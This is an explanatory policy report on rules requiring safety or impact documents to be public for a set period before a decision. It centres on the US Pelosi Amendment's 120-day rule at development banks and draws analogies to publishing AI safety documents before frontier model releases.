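# Publishing safety documents before a release or funding decision

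## What advance disclosure means and what it is supposed to achieve

An advance-disclosure rule requires a specified document to be public for a set time before someone may make a specified decision. Governments and international lenders apply such rules mainly to decisions that are hard to undo, such as approving a loan for a dam or a permit for a mine. The document is usually an impact assessment, which covers a proposal's likely environmental or social harms, the alternatives to it, and measures that would reduce the harm. The best-known example is the Pelosi Amendment, a 1989 US law that bars American representatives at development banks from voting for an environmentally significant project until its assessment has been available for 120 days. Developers of the most capable AI models now publish safety documents, and a similar rule could require them to do so a fixed time before release.

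The general idea is older than the American law. Under the *Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment*, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) issued in January 1987, experts, agencies and members of the public should have a chance to comment on an assessment, and the authority should hold off its decision until "an appropriate period has elapsed" to consider the comments. UNEP did not specify a number of days.

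### The four parts of a rule

A complete rule has a trigger, a document, a disclosure period and a consequence.

The trigger is the test that decides which proposals the rule covers. UNEP wanted clear criteria so that officials could quickly identify covered activities, and suggested lists of harmful activities, lists of sensitive places or a short first evaluation. The American law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, has a looser test, which covers any proposal likely to have a "significant impact on the environment". A loose trigger gives a good deal of power to whoever applies it, because the rule's other requirements don't apply to a proposal that falls outside it.

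The minimum contents UNEP sets for the document include practical alternatives, cumulative and long-term effects, gaps in the assessors' knowledge and a brief non-technical summary. The American law also requires an analysis of alternatives and cumulative impacts, but it allows the public to receive a comprehensive summary, without proprietary information, instead of the full text.

The disclosure period is the minimum number of days between publication and the decision. The consequence is what happens if someone decides too early. For example, a court might void the decision, or a regulator might impose a fine. The American law can't bind an international bank, so its consequence applies only to the American vote, and the other members can still approve the loan. UNEP's principles have no consequence beyond a call for "appropriate measures" to ensure implementation, so they are more a statement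 of good practice than a full rule.

A dam loan shows how the parts work together. A multilateral development bank, such as the World Bank, is owned by many governments and finances projects in developing countries. Its staff prepare each loan, and a board of executive directors approves or rejects it. Each director votes on behalf of one or more member governments, so a single vote against a loan rarely decides the outcome.

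The World Bank's *Investment Project Financing* (2014) divides a project into identification, preparation, appraisal, approval, implementation and completion. Staff place each project in one of four risk classes, from Low to High, under the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing*. *Review Process*, a piece of World Bank guidance on environmental assessment, puts the screening at identification and the assessment alongside the feasibility studies, with the final text due at the bank before appraisal. With a 120-day period and invented dates, the sequence for a dam would run like this:

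| Time | What happens | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early in year one | A government proposes a dam, and bank staff class it as High Risk | Trigger |
| Rest of year one | The borrower studies the dam's effects and the alternatives while engineers test its feasibility | Document |
| 1 March, year two | The borrower and the bank publish the assessment, and the directors receive it | The disclosure period begins |
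| March to June | Residents, campaign groups and other governments read and comment; staff appraise the project and negotiate conditions | Disclosure period |
| 29 June | Day 120: the board may vote with every director free to support the loan | The disclosure period ends |
| Had the board voted on 1 June | Only 92 days would have passed, so the American director could not vote in favour | Consequence |

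### Same-day publication, confidential notice and licensing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its developer trains and tests it, often uses it internally for a while, and then releases it, either by giving customers access over the internet or by publishing the trained model for anyone to download. The developer decides when each stage happens and usually describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. People often confuse advance disclosure with three other arrangements, all of which could be used for AI.

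Publishing a safety document on the day of a release or decision leaves outsiders no time to use it beforehand. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a US bill under which smaller developers would publish transparency reports "concurrent with a release". Customers would already have the model by the time anyone had read the report. The World Bank's *Simultaneous Disclosure* policy is a partial form of advance disclosure. It allows certain board papers to become public before the board considers them, provided the client agrees in writing, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number of days.

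Under confidential notice, only officials see the material. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* puts the number of evaluations it had completed at more than 40. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request so that capability assessments could take place, then launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. Sanford and Fletcher (1998), in *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies*, a study for the US Congress, found that the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, shared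 its monthly list of pending projects with member governments but not with the public. Confidential review may well go deeper than public review, because officials can examine things that no company would ever publish. But outsiders can't contribute what they know or check the officials' work.

A licence also differs from advance disclosure because it requires an authority's approval. Under a pure advance-disclosure rule, the decision-maker may go ahead once the notice period ends, even if every comment was hostile. According to LawAI, senior US officials have considered mandatory licensing of frontier models, patterned on the Food and Drug Administration. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that government should be able to block models that present unacceptable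 risks.

Some proposals fall between disclosure and a requirement for permission. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release but would not let CAISI stop the release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This resembles a disclosure period in which CAISI is the only reader. A government can also combine disclosure with a permission requirement, as UNEP's principles do by providing for public comment before an authority grants or refuses permission.

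A waiting period alone is not advance disclosure. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a wait gives the company's staff time to think, but outsiders have nothing to review unless the company also publishes a document.

### The case for publishing early

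The main argument for advance disclosure is that outsiders will find errors while the decision can still change. People who live along a river may know things about it that the engineers don't. Sanford and Fletcher report that in some dam projects, experts at US agencies found that the assessment contained no analysis of downstream effects, a major omission. The preamble to the *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), an environmental treaty, also states that public participation improves decisions and their implementation, though this is a statement of belief rather than evidence.

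Advance disclosure works only if competent people read the document. At a 2024 forum recorded in the Bretton Woods Project's *Adequate disclosure, public review, and consultation for environmental and social impacts* (2024), a member of the World Bank Group's dispute resolution service pointed out that the reports are technical and that language is a barrier. According to Sanford and Fletcher, the World Bank's public information centre handled 20,546 requests in 1996, by telephone or in person, from people whose affiliation it could identify. Over two-thirds came from businesses and less than 3% from non-governmental organisations, and environmental assessments made up 7% of the documents that the centre handed out. These figures leave out anyone who read an assessment in the borrowing country or got a copy from a campaign group, so they don't show how many affected people read one. They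 do suggest that publishing a document isn't enough to get critical readers.

The readers also need enough time, and the decision must still be open when they start reading. For environmental plans and programmes, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006* (2006) requires opportunities to participate "when all options are still open". That condition is harder to meet than a minimum number of days for comment. The European Environmental Bureau's (2026) digest of Aarhus compliance cases has separate headings for unreasonable durations of public participation and for participation after construction had started or finished. Sanford and Fletcher found that development banks generally released project summaries only after settling a project's overall scope and design. In the dam example, the villagers might have the full 120 days and still be too late to get the dam moved,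 though in time to improve the resettlement plan.

An AI developer that publishes after training is in a similar position. It has already spent the money and built the model, but it can still change the safeguards, who can use the model, and the release date. So a decision can be more or less open, and a disclosure rule might be worth having even if it affects only the later choices.

Finally, someone must be required to consider the public's comments. The American law requires the Treasury to take account of recommendations from interested members of the public. Lawmakers easily leave this requirement out. When the Ecologic Institute compared drafts of an EU rule on energy and climate planning with the Aarhus requirements, it found that the Commission's and the Council's versions failed to require due account to be taken of the outcome of public participation, and it rated the Parliament's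 version as mixed.

Advance disclosure may also improve a document that attracts no comments, because people tend to check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. This depends on the author believing that a capable reader might notice a weak passage and that getting caught would have consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a related claim about incentives, that a transparent evidence environment can protect consumers and give recognition to leading safety practices. The incentive to take care gives only limited support to a waiting period, however, since an author whose report will appear on release day has much the same reason to be careful. The extra days do make mistakes more serious for the author, because exposure before the decision can delay or sink the proposal, while exposure afterwards may only cause embarrassment.

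Advance disclosure is also meant to make decision-makers accountable. Once an assessment is public, the public can see when decision-makers ignore a warning in it. Under UNEP's principles, they would also put their reasons in writing and make the decision available to interested people. The World Bank cited accountability to its shareholders as one reason for its 1994 disclosure policy. Sanford and Fletcher describe assessments as benchmarks for judging a project when trouble arises during construction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more broadly that sharing detailed AI risk analyses with the public improves societal oversight.

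Advance disclosure can achieve its purpose only if someone has the standing to demand an answer. Bank directors are at least accountable to governments, but an AI company's managers are accountable first to its owners, so a rule for AI releases would probably have to specify who else may demand an answer.

### The case against

The obvious drawback of advance disclosure is delay, and how much it matters varies enormously with the decision. Four months matter little to a dam that takes years to build, particularly if appraisal and negotiation continue meanwhile, although the delay does some harm to people waiting for electricity. Delay matters more in AI, which moves faster. When Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers from one another, and their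 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A 120-day period would be nearly three times as long. A rule that covered every domestic developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage, since domestic rivals would wait too, but it would not affect rivals abroad.

An author who expects hostile readers may write defensively rather than carefully, padding the document, hedging every finding and keeping real doubts out of writing. Some bank staff described related behaviour to Sanford and Fletcher. They said project managers had tried, often successfully, to get their projects into the second risk category, which required less analysis, though resistance to the top category seemed to have eased by the later 1990s. Whether publicity makes authors more candid or more cautious probably depends on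 the penalties. Authors will learn to keep quiet about a gap if admitting it can get a proposal rejected and omitting it can't.

Critics also worry about ritual compliance, where everyone meets every deadline and nothing changes. Sanford and Fletcher describe environmental assessments as running on a "parallel track", separate from project design. *The evolution of environmental assessment in the World Bank* argues that a good report is necessary but insufficient, because political will and institutional capacity may be missing. At the 2024 forum, one participant mentioned a project in Georgia with 6,000 consultations and asked what meaningful consultation was supposed to mean. Another said that staff incentives favoured disbursing money.

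*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. It says that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety. A waiting period could make that worse if people take 120 days without objections as a sign that experts looked and found nothing.

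The last objection is that making some information public does harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a transparency-security trade-off: openness enables accountability and trust, while secrecy protects against people who would exploit the same knowledge. A bank's private client worries about commercial harm, but an AI developer also has to worry about misuse, because an account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack is useful to both reviewers and attackers. Publishing before release may be less dangerous than it sounds, since most outsiders don't yet have the model, but it gives competitors a head start.

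The usual compromise is redaction, the removal of protected material before publication, but the missing passages may be the ones a competent reader most needs. Redaction is also open to abuse. Jason Weiner of Bank Climate Advocates complained at the 2024 forum that the IFC was using client sensitivity and an exception for internal deliberations to withhold finished analyses.

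## The 120-day rule for US votes at development banks

The Pelosi Amendment grew out of two complaints about the development banks in the 1980s. The banks had no systematic way of studying environmental damage before they lent, and the campaign groups that exposed much of the damage could rarely get project plans. Sanford and Fletcher trace the pressure on the banks back to congressional hearings in 1983. Over the next few years, Congress passed several provisions that pressed the banks to take the environment more seriously and made future American funding depend on improvement. In 1986 it told the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to set up an early-warning system for harmful projects. The World Bank created a central environment division in 1987, but by 1989 the banks still had no formal procedure for assessing their projects' environmental effects.

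Nancy Pelosi, who had recently entered the House of Representatives, then sponsored the amendment that bears her name. It became law on 19 December 1989 and took effect two years later. *BIC Recognizes Speaker Nancy Pelosi's Contributions to Accountability and Sustainability*, a 2022 tribute from the Bank Information Center, a Washington campaign group, calls it the most significant legislation on American policy at the banks in 35 years. This is an advocate's judgement, but Sanford and Fletcher, who wrote for Congress, also report that most observers gave the amendment much of the credit for the assessment procedures the banks adopted in the 1990s.

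### What the statute requires

Section 262m-7 in Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the Treasury Secretary to instruct the American executive director at each bank not to vote for a proposal that is likely to have a significant environmental impact, unless the Secretary determines that two conditions have held for at least 120 days before the vote:

1. The borrower or the bank has completed an assessment, and the bank's directors have access to it. The assessment must cover the alternatives to the proposal as well as its impacts, including cumulative impacts and those of associated works.
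2. Affected groups and local non-governmental organisations have access to the assessment, or to a comprehensive summary without proprietary information, and the bank has posted a notice on its website.

Before making the determination, the Secretary must consult the State Department, USAID and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On paper the default favours disclosure, because the director can't vote yes unless the Treasury establishes that the 120 days have passed.

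The section also requires the Treasury to negotiate with the other member countries and with bank managers for policies that would give the public in every member country the same 120 days. Congress allowed 18 months for the banks to develop a procedure for systematic assessment, and told the Treasury to draw on UNEP's principles in proposing one. These duties probably did more than the vote to change what the banks published, though they get less attention.

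Congress has amended the section twice. In 1997 it added the International Finance Corporation (IFC) to the banks covered, and in 2004 it rewrote the central paragraph and the list of banks. The table compares the original text with the current one.

| | Text of 1989 | Text since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any "action" that would have a significant effect on the human environment | Any proposal, including a loan, credit, grant or guarantee, that is likely to have a significant environmental impact |
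| Contents of the assessment | Impacts and alternatives | Impacts, with associated and cumulative ones named, and alternatives |
| Check before the vote | No formal finding | A determination by the Treasury after consulting three other agencies |
| Public version | Full assessment or comprehensive summary | The same, with proprietary information removed and a notice on the bank's website |
| Exception | The Treasury could waive public disclosure to protect the confidential relationship between a borrowing country and the bank | None |
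| Banks covered | Not defined | A list that includes the IFC, other named institutions and their subsidiaries |

The loss of the exception was a bigger change than it looks, because a waiver could have kept the public from seeing any assessment at all, while redaction removes only some passages. Under the 1989 text, the Treasury needed "compelling reasons" for a waiver and had to report each one to Congress, and the House Banking Committee wanted waivers to be rare. A copy of the section that the Government Publishing Office attested on 13 November 2025 lists no amendment after 2004.

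The statute doesn't define "significant", and the officials who applied it in the 1990s admitted to Sanford and Fletcher that their interagency group had no objective standard, though they said its members could recognise a significant project when they saw one. In some ways a project counted as significant if enough campaign groups were worried about it. *International Environmental Oversight* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes a similar reliance on judgement a decade later. A Treasury economist told the auditors that she checked whether an assessment dealt properly with associated and cumulative impacts by asking herself whether the evidence "seems reasonable".

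One advantage of this vagueness is that the Treasury doesn't have to accept the risk category a bank gives its own project, so a bank can't escape the rule simply by putting a harmful project in the second category. But American officials can only question projects they know something about, and the banks published much less about second-category projects. When the Americans asked for a higher category, they rarely got it. Sometimes bank staff ordered a further study instead.

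The 120-day rule also applies only when there is a vote. Development banks often approve one large loan that a local agency then divides among smaller projects, many of them not yet chosen when the board votes. Sanford and Fletcher looked at several such loans from the Inter-American Development Bank to El Salvador and Honduras. The borrowing agencies had firm procedures for assessing the smaller projects but did not have to publish the results. Senior managers at several of them said they would have been willing to run a disclosure system if the bank had required one and included the cost in the loan. GAO found the same gap in 2008. The American director votes on the framework, but later projects under it never reach the board, and the Treasury decides case by case how closely to review them.

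The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a legal campaign group, had objected to another narrowing in 1992. The original amendment covered any "action" by a bank, but the Treasury's rule implementing it mentioned only projects. That seemed to leave out bank policies and adjustment loans, which pay a government to change its economic policies. CIEL's objection was reasonable, because a change in farm subsidies can lead to more forest clearing than a road does. But nobody had a good method for predicting the environmental effects of such a loan, so it is unclear what the Treasury would have checked.

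If a proposal fails the test, the American director can abstain or vote no, and the executive branch counts both as opposition. That practice goes back to a 1977 human rights law that required American directors to "oppose" certain loans. The amendment's House sponsor said "oppose" meant voting no, the Senate sponsor said abstaining would also count, and the executive branch chose the Senate sponsor's reading. GAO reports that the United States held 16.41% of the votes in 2008 at the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which is part of the World Bank. Loans there need a majority, so the United States can't stop one by itself, whether it abstains or votes no.

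### The dispute over the IFC

For most of the 1990s the Treasury maintained that the rule did not apply to the IFC or to the private-sector lending of the regional banks. Sanford and Fletcher describe its three arguments. First, the amendment referred to "borrower countries", and the IFC had none because it lends to companies without a government guarantee, so it was not a multilateral development bank in the relevant sense. Second, private deals move faster than public ones and involve more confidential information, so 120 days would be unworkable. Third, Congress had known of this interpretation since 1990 and had not overturned it, which the Treasury's lawyers took as acceptance.

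The last argument is the weakest, because Congress could hardly have accepted in 1990 an interpretation that the Treasury did not state publicly until 1993. The first argument also has a problem, because the executive branch had always treated the IFC as covered by the early-warning system, which is in the same title of the same act. Sanford and Fletcher call the legal case strained.

They have more sympathy for the practical argument about speed, and point out that there is nothing special about the number 120. But the evidence on whether private lenders could follow the rule was mixed. The Inter-American Development Bank applied a 120-day period to its private loans and seemed to manage. The IFC reported that in 1995 it had released the assessments for over half of its highest-risk projects more than 120 days before the board considered them, although its own policy required only 60. So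 many private projects could meet the deadline. The others might have been urgent, or their sponsors might have had no reason to publish sooner.

In 1994 Congress made half of the IFC's American funding for the next fiscal year conditional on a finding that the IFC was pursuing reforms comparable to the World Bank's on the environment, disclosure and resettlement. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin made that finding in April 1995. Lawrence Summers, then an under secretary, noted in a memorandum to Rubin that the Treasury's own environmental group believed the IFC had not met the conditions. Congress settled the question in 1997 by naming the IFC in the statute.

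The rule governed the American director's vote but not the IFC's own disclosure period, which in 2008 was still 60 days for its highest-risk projects. Treasury officials told GAO that the IFC typically could not extend this to 120 days because of its clients' financing needs. The United States therefore could not support any environmentally significant project that the IFC published for only its own minimum period, however good the assessment was.

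### Who starts the clock

To apply the 120-day rule, someone has to decide when a document became available and to whom. In the mid-1990s, Treasury officials presumed that an assessment was publicly available once the borrower released it locally, so the 120 days included the time needed to send it abroad or get it to people in remote areas.

Suppose a ministry puts a dam assessment on display in the capital on 1 March. The bank posts a notice on its website on 1 April, and copies arrive on 1 May in the valley that the dam would flood. The board votes on 29 June. Counting from the ministry's release, the public has had 120 days, so the American director may vote yes. Counting from the website notice, the public has had 89 days, and the villagers have had copies for 59.

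Since 2004 the website notice has been part of the second condition, so on a natural reading the notice must also be at least 120 days old, and the loan in the example would now fail. A website date is also easier to check than a release in a distant ministry, but it does not prove when the document was disclosed. A Treasury official told GAO that reviewers tried to work out the actual disclosure date, which was not always the date on the documents. Staff took it from the bank's website, the board papers, a project data sheet or bank employees, and looked at the local release date if there was one. Because they usually did this shortly before the vote, they could not verify that the document had gone up on the stated day.

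The Treasury's early decisions were a good deal looser than either way of counting. Its 1992 rule treated the requirement for government and public review as satisfied if a summary circulated and the full assessment was available on request. Sanford and Fletcher describe several votes that went further still:

- In April 1992 the United States supported a World Bank power loan to an Asian country although nobody had circulated the assessment. The Treasury accepted that it was "available" on request and told the bank to do better next time.
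- In June 1992 it supported a World Bank loan to a Latin American country although the American director had received the summary less than two months before. Bank staff said that the study was five months old and that anyone could have asked for it.
- In December 1992 and February 1993 it accepted the same argument for loans to two large Asian countries. In one of these cases the Treasury doubted that members of the public could have got a copy without the US government's help, and supported the loan anyway.

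It was not consistent about this. In May 1992 the United States opposed an African Development Bank loan because the assessment had not reached the director or the public in time, even though the date on the document suggested it was finished earlier.

Treating a document in a staff member's files as disclosed defeats most of the purpose of a disclosure period. People can't request a study they don't know exists, and some borrowing countries had no established way to request one. Sanford and Fletcher note that the Treasury had dropped this position by the time they wrote. But its officials still gave the banks the benefit of the doubt when counting days, which is nearly the opposite of the statute's default.

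Officials used the deadline as a bargaining tool. If an environmental problem came up late, they could ask enough questions to delay the vote until 120 days had passed. Some bankers took the number very seriously. In 1996, managers at the Asian Development Bank postponed a project because its assessment had circulated for only 119 days.

### The voting record from 1992 to 1996

One can count American opposition in these years by the memoranda in which senior Treasury officials decided to oppose a loan and gave their reasons, or by the votes that the American directors cast. The totals differ, perhaps because a board sometimes voted separately on two parts of one project.

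The memoranda show why the Treasury objected. Sanford and Fletcher sorted them as follows:

| Reason given in the memorandum | 1992 | 1993 | 1994–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment not available 120 days before the vote | 53 | 13 | 2 |
| Not available in time, and parts of the project needed more study | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Not available in time, and definite objections to the project | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Assessment did not circulate widely enough | 5 | 0 | 0 |
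| Assessment available, but problems with the project | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment on time but inadequate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 80 | 21 | 9 |

Late or poorly circulated assessments were the main reason in 75 of the 80 memoranda in 1992 and 18 of the 21 in 1993. Over the next three years, lateness alone accounted for only two, and another three involved both lateness and serious objections to the project. Some of these concerned second-category projects that American analysts thought significant, although the bank had not required a full assessment.

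The votes fell just as sharply. Sanford and Fletcher's list has 86 votes in 1992, 26 in 1993 and nine from 1994 to 1996, although their text gives ten for the last period. Only nine of the 121 listed votes were against a project, and the rest were abstentions. A few of the votes rested on environmental grounds other than the Pelosi Amendment. Two projects, the Jamuna Bridge in Bangladesh and a power scheme in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, account for five of the last nine votes because each came before a board more than once.

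The 86 loans that the United States opposed in 1992 included water supplies, roads, fisheries and rural electrification as well as dams and power stations. Most of the objections were to late or missing paperwork rather than the projects themselves. In February 1992 the Treasury noted that it had only just seen the first loan whose assessment had arrived 120 days before the vote.

### Why American opposition fell

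The simplest explanation for the fall is that the banks started publishing on time. The Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development wrote a 120-day period into their own procedures. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had no such requirement but usually released assessments early enough to meet the American deadline (the next section covers the banks' own periods). Bank staff knew that publishing late would lose them the American vote, and they tried to avoid it.

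Greater leniency at the Treasury doesn't explain the fall in objections very well. In 1992 and 1993, when opposition was at its height, the Treasury accepted documents that nobody had circulated, and its interpretation had become stricter by the time the number of objections collapsed. A better reason for caution is that both counts include only projects that the Treasury noticed. They may therefore omit damaging projects that a bank put in its second category and published little about.

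CIEL wanted the US government to publish the banks' studies itself and send them to people in developing countries, with 120 days for comments instead of the two weeks that the 1992 rule allowed. The Treasury preferred to push each bank to set up its own disclosure system. This avoided repeated fights over documents that other governments wanted to keep confidential, and Sanford and Fletcher report that most analysts thought it the better approach. It also allowed every reader to benefit, not only those who dealt with Washington.

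As the timing of assessments improved, the Treasury began objecting to their content. It opposed loans whose assessments ignored resettlement or failed to examine alternatives, and in 1994 it opposed a power loan in El Salvador because the public had too little say. In one of the few cases where someone checked the result of a specific US objection on the ground, Sanford and Fletcher later confirmed that public participation had improved after the Inter-American Development Bank stressed it in carrying out the project.

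Much of the rule's influence was informal, and very little of it was recorded in writing. American officials asked questions while a project was still being prepared, and bank staff sometimes added information or changed the project before it reached the board. Other countries' directors also began to raise environmental questions before votes, though they seldom joined the Americans in opposing a loan.

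The officials depended heavily on campaign groups. In the mid-1990s the Treasury had three people working mainly on the environment at all the banks, and the State Department, EPA and USAID normally had one each. On the first Tuesday of each month they met 30 to 40 people at what participants called the Tuesday Group, chaired by USAID and the Bank Information Center. Groups in Washington passed on what their contacts near the projects had seen, and officials relayed the banks' replies. Published assessments made this exchange far more useful, because the groups could compare a bank's account of a project with what local people reported.

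This is about the closest historical example of competent outsiders using a disclosure period as intended. But the process concentrated on a few projects that campaigners had already identified, and the campaigners' priorities sometimes differed from the government's. Local people often heard of a project only when an international group contacted them.

USAID's early-warning system was supposed to give the government its own source of information on bank projects. American embassies and aid missions would study pending projects in their countries, and USAID would report the troubling ones to Congress twice a year. Until the banks became more open in 1992, its reports were among the few public documents that assessed projects before approval. After that, according to the people Sanford and Fletcher interviewed, the system rarely identified a problem that others had missed. Most missions had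 neither the time nor the skills for the work. The March 1996 report covered 21 projects worldwide, while in January 1997 the World Bank alone had 190 under consideration for sub-Saharan Africa.

USAID later covered fewer projects in more depth. Its 1999 report briefly discussed 29 projects, and its April 2008 report analysed nine in detail, with help from a technical expert and sometimes site visits. *Bush Administration Stifles Environmental Reviews of International Projects US AID*, an undated press release from the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), alleged that the Treasury had told USAID to cut critical findings from its reports to Congress. One of these findings was that nearly half of the money lent by the banks had received no environmental review. That figure is hard to interpret because many loans, such as those for schools or clinics, don't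 need an assessment.

The November 2025 version of the U.S. Code still makes the administrator of USAID responsible for organising these reviews, in consultation with the Treasury and the State Department. It calls for analysis "well in advance" of approval, but only "where feasible". Sanford and Fletcher warned in 1998 that the system would weaken as USAID closed missions abroad, leaving the government to rely almost entirely on the banks and the public for information.

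### The audit of 2008

GAO examined the World Bank Group's proposals from January 2004 to May 2008. The American director withheld support from 34 of them because they did not meet the amendment's requirements, but the board approved all 34. Of these, 23 were in the highest risk category, roughly one in eight of the about 180 proposals in that category. The other 11 were in lower categories. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for the 1990s, which include the regional banks.

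Boards approved the project in all 34 votes in which the United States declined to give its support, so the American vote had almost no power over a project once it reached the board. The rule may still have had an effect earlier, because projects whose documents were published on time to keep the American vote are not among the 34. The 34 were proposals whose sponsors could not wait or did not care. American officials told GAO that a withheld vote seldom led to any changes. They named two exceptions, a World Bank road project in the Philippines and an Asian Development Bank study of roads through Indonesian national parks. Both changed after the United States circulated a statement, the night before the vote, that it would vote no.

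The rule could also prevent the US government from supporting projects it favored, as happened with one development project in Iraq whose assessment missed the deadline. Treasury officials seemed fairly comfortable with the outcome, since the board approved the project anyway. The consequence of missing the deadline was weak enough that the government could obey the law and still get the loan it wanted.

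American experts could still object to a project that met the deadline. USAID and EPA recommended against a hydroelectric dam at Bujagali in Uganda because they thought the environmental analysis was incomplete and the work on endangered species was inadequate. The Treasury supported the dam on economic grounds and judged that the sponsor's measures would reduce the harm sufficiently. USAID later pointed out that the African Development Bank's own compliance unit had agreed that the analysis was incomplete.

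Although the public had 120 days, the audit found that the Treasury usually began its review only when the board had scheduled a vote, one to three weeks ahead. About a week before the vote, an interagency group met for an hour to discuss an average of 60 proposals from all the banks, or one minute each, and sometimes about 150. The other agencies relied on the Treasury to tell them which proposals were worrying. In 2007, the Treasury identified more than 95 World Bank Group proposals with potentially significant impacts but flagged only 14 of them in the group's agendas.

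The design was often final by the time the environmental assessment was published. Construction of one IFC-financed gold mine in Guatemala began a month before the board voted, despite inadequate consultation and a risk of water contamination, according to USAID. Sponsors of private projects often have other funding, so they can start work without waiting for the bank. USAID told Congress in April 2008 that even 120 days left too little opportunity to prevent or reduce harm.

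The Treasury agreed that it had followed the required procedures but disputed GAO's conclusion that its efforts had little impact. In a letter printed with the audit, it complained that GAO had looked at failed attempts to block projects and left out the Treasury's work "behind the scenes" to influence their design. GAO replied that the Treasury had given it no information to measure that influence, and that Treasury officials had said they could not determine its effect.

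The informal bargaining the Treasury described probably did happen, since Sanford and Fletcher had found the same kind ten years earlier. But the Treasury had made its claim very difficult to test. It kept no running database of its reviews under the amendment, and it generally wrote no memorandum when it supported a project. In August 2008 it was still preparing the annual report to Congress for fiscal year 2006. Anyone who wanted to know whether an American question had improved a project would have had to ask the people involved.

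USAID objected on different grounds, saying GAO's focus on the last three weeks was misleading because the assessment had normally been public for months by then. Officials could read it as soon as it came out, visit the site, talk to the people affected and make recommendations to the bank while there was still time to discuss them. USAID said it had recommended this approach since 2002. GAO answered that the law doesn't specify when agencies must start, and that USAID had acknowledged it could do this for only a limited number of projects. The Treasury promised to bring its list of projects expected over the next 6 to 12 months into the weekly discussions and to show each project's environmental category on the agenda.

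## How development banks classify projects and count the days

Each development bank has its own disclosure rules, separate from the American voting condition. Under these rules, staff give each project a risk category, which determines how much the borrower must study and, at most of the banks, how many days the study must be public before the board meets.

### From screening to the board vote

The World Bank issued its current procedure for project loans to governments in January 2026. The text is interim, and the bank plans to revise it again to reflect the roles of some new environmental units. In the first step, screening, staff and the borrower work out what the project could damage, and staff put the project in one of four classes: High, Substantial, Moderate or Low Risk. They consider the project's type, size and location, how able and willing the borrower is to manage the harm, and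 whether there is conflict in the area. So the same dam could be High Risk in one country and Substantial Risk in another.

A typical High Risk project has most of these features: permanent or irreversible harm, great size or reach, serious cumulative effects, serious cross-border effects, and a high probability of serious damage to health or the environment. Staff also consider whether the site is especially sensitive, whether the proposed safeguards are unproven, and whether the project could provoke social conflict. The harm from a Substantial Risk project is mostly temporary, predictable or reversible. A High Risk project affects a "large to very large" area or population and a Substantial Risk project a "medium to large" one, so a large project could go in either class. Staff weigh the factors together rather than adding up a score.

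The project's environmental specialist recommends a class, an environmental manager clears it, and the bank's chief environmental and social standards officer settles any disagreement. Within five business days of the first management review, the bank must publish a short summary with the expected risks, the class, and the type and rough timing of the assessment. The summary's publication is probably the best time for an outsider to dispute the class, though there is no assessment to read yet.

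The borrower then carries out the assessment. Before the bank begins its appraisal, it must publish the borrower's drafts, its own review of the risks, a plan for consulting the public, and a commitment plan listing what the borrower promises to do and by when. For the two higher classes, the drafts should identify gaps in the data and explain how much they matter for the decision. The documents must also be published in the borrowing country. If negotiations change the commitment plan, the bank publishes the new version. The paper for the board summarises the assessment, reports the issues people raised and how the project will deal with them, and confirms that the available documents are public.

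The procedure sets no minimum number of days between publication and the vote. If the bank published a dam assessment on 30 April, began appraisal on 1 May and sent the loan to the board on 29 June, readers would have 60 days and the bank would comply. It would also comply if the appraisal and negotiations took three weeks. The American vote gives the bank a reason to allow more time, but that pressure comes from US law.

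Under its *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a Beijing-based lender, must publish the client's draft documents at least 60 calendar days before it considers a Category A project for approval, and at least 30 calendar days before it considers a Category B project. The bank is supposed to publish "as early as feasible" while it is still examining the project. Clients must consult affected people and include a record of the consultations in the assessment. The approval papers then have to describe how the client took the comments into account.

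Under AIIB's *Directive on the Environmental and Social Framework* (2026), a specialist assigned to the project proposes the category, an adviser from a separate policy group approves it, and the project team leader publishes the documents. This division is a sensible safeguard because the people preparing a loan have the most to gain from a low category. However, the adviser is still a bank employee, and the president has the final say on how to apply the directive.

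### The periods at six banks

| Bank | Date of the rule | Minimum time in public |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank (lends to governments) | 2026 | No number of days; drafts must be public before appraisal begins |
| IFC (lends to companies) | 2012 | Category A: 60 days; Category B: 30 days |
| Asian Development Bank | 2026 | High Risk: 120 days |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 2019 | Category A: 120 days for public projects, 60 for private ones |
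| African Development Bank | 2013 | Category 1: 120 days for public projects, 60 for private ones; Category 2: 30 days |
| AIIB | 2024 | Category A: 60 days; Category B: 30 days; the same for public and private projects |

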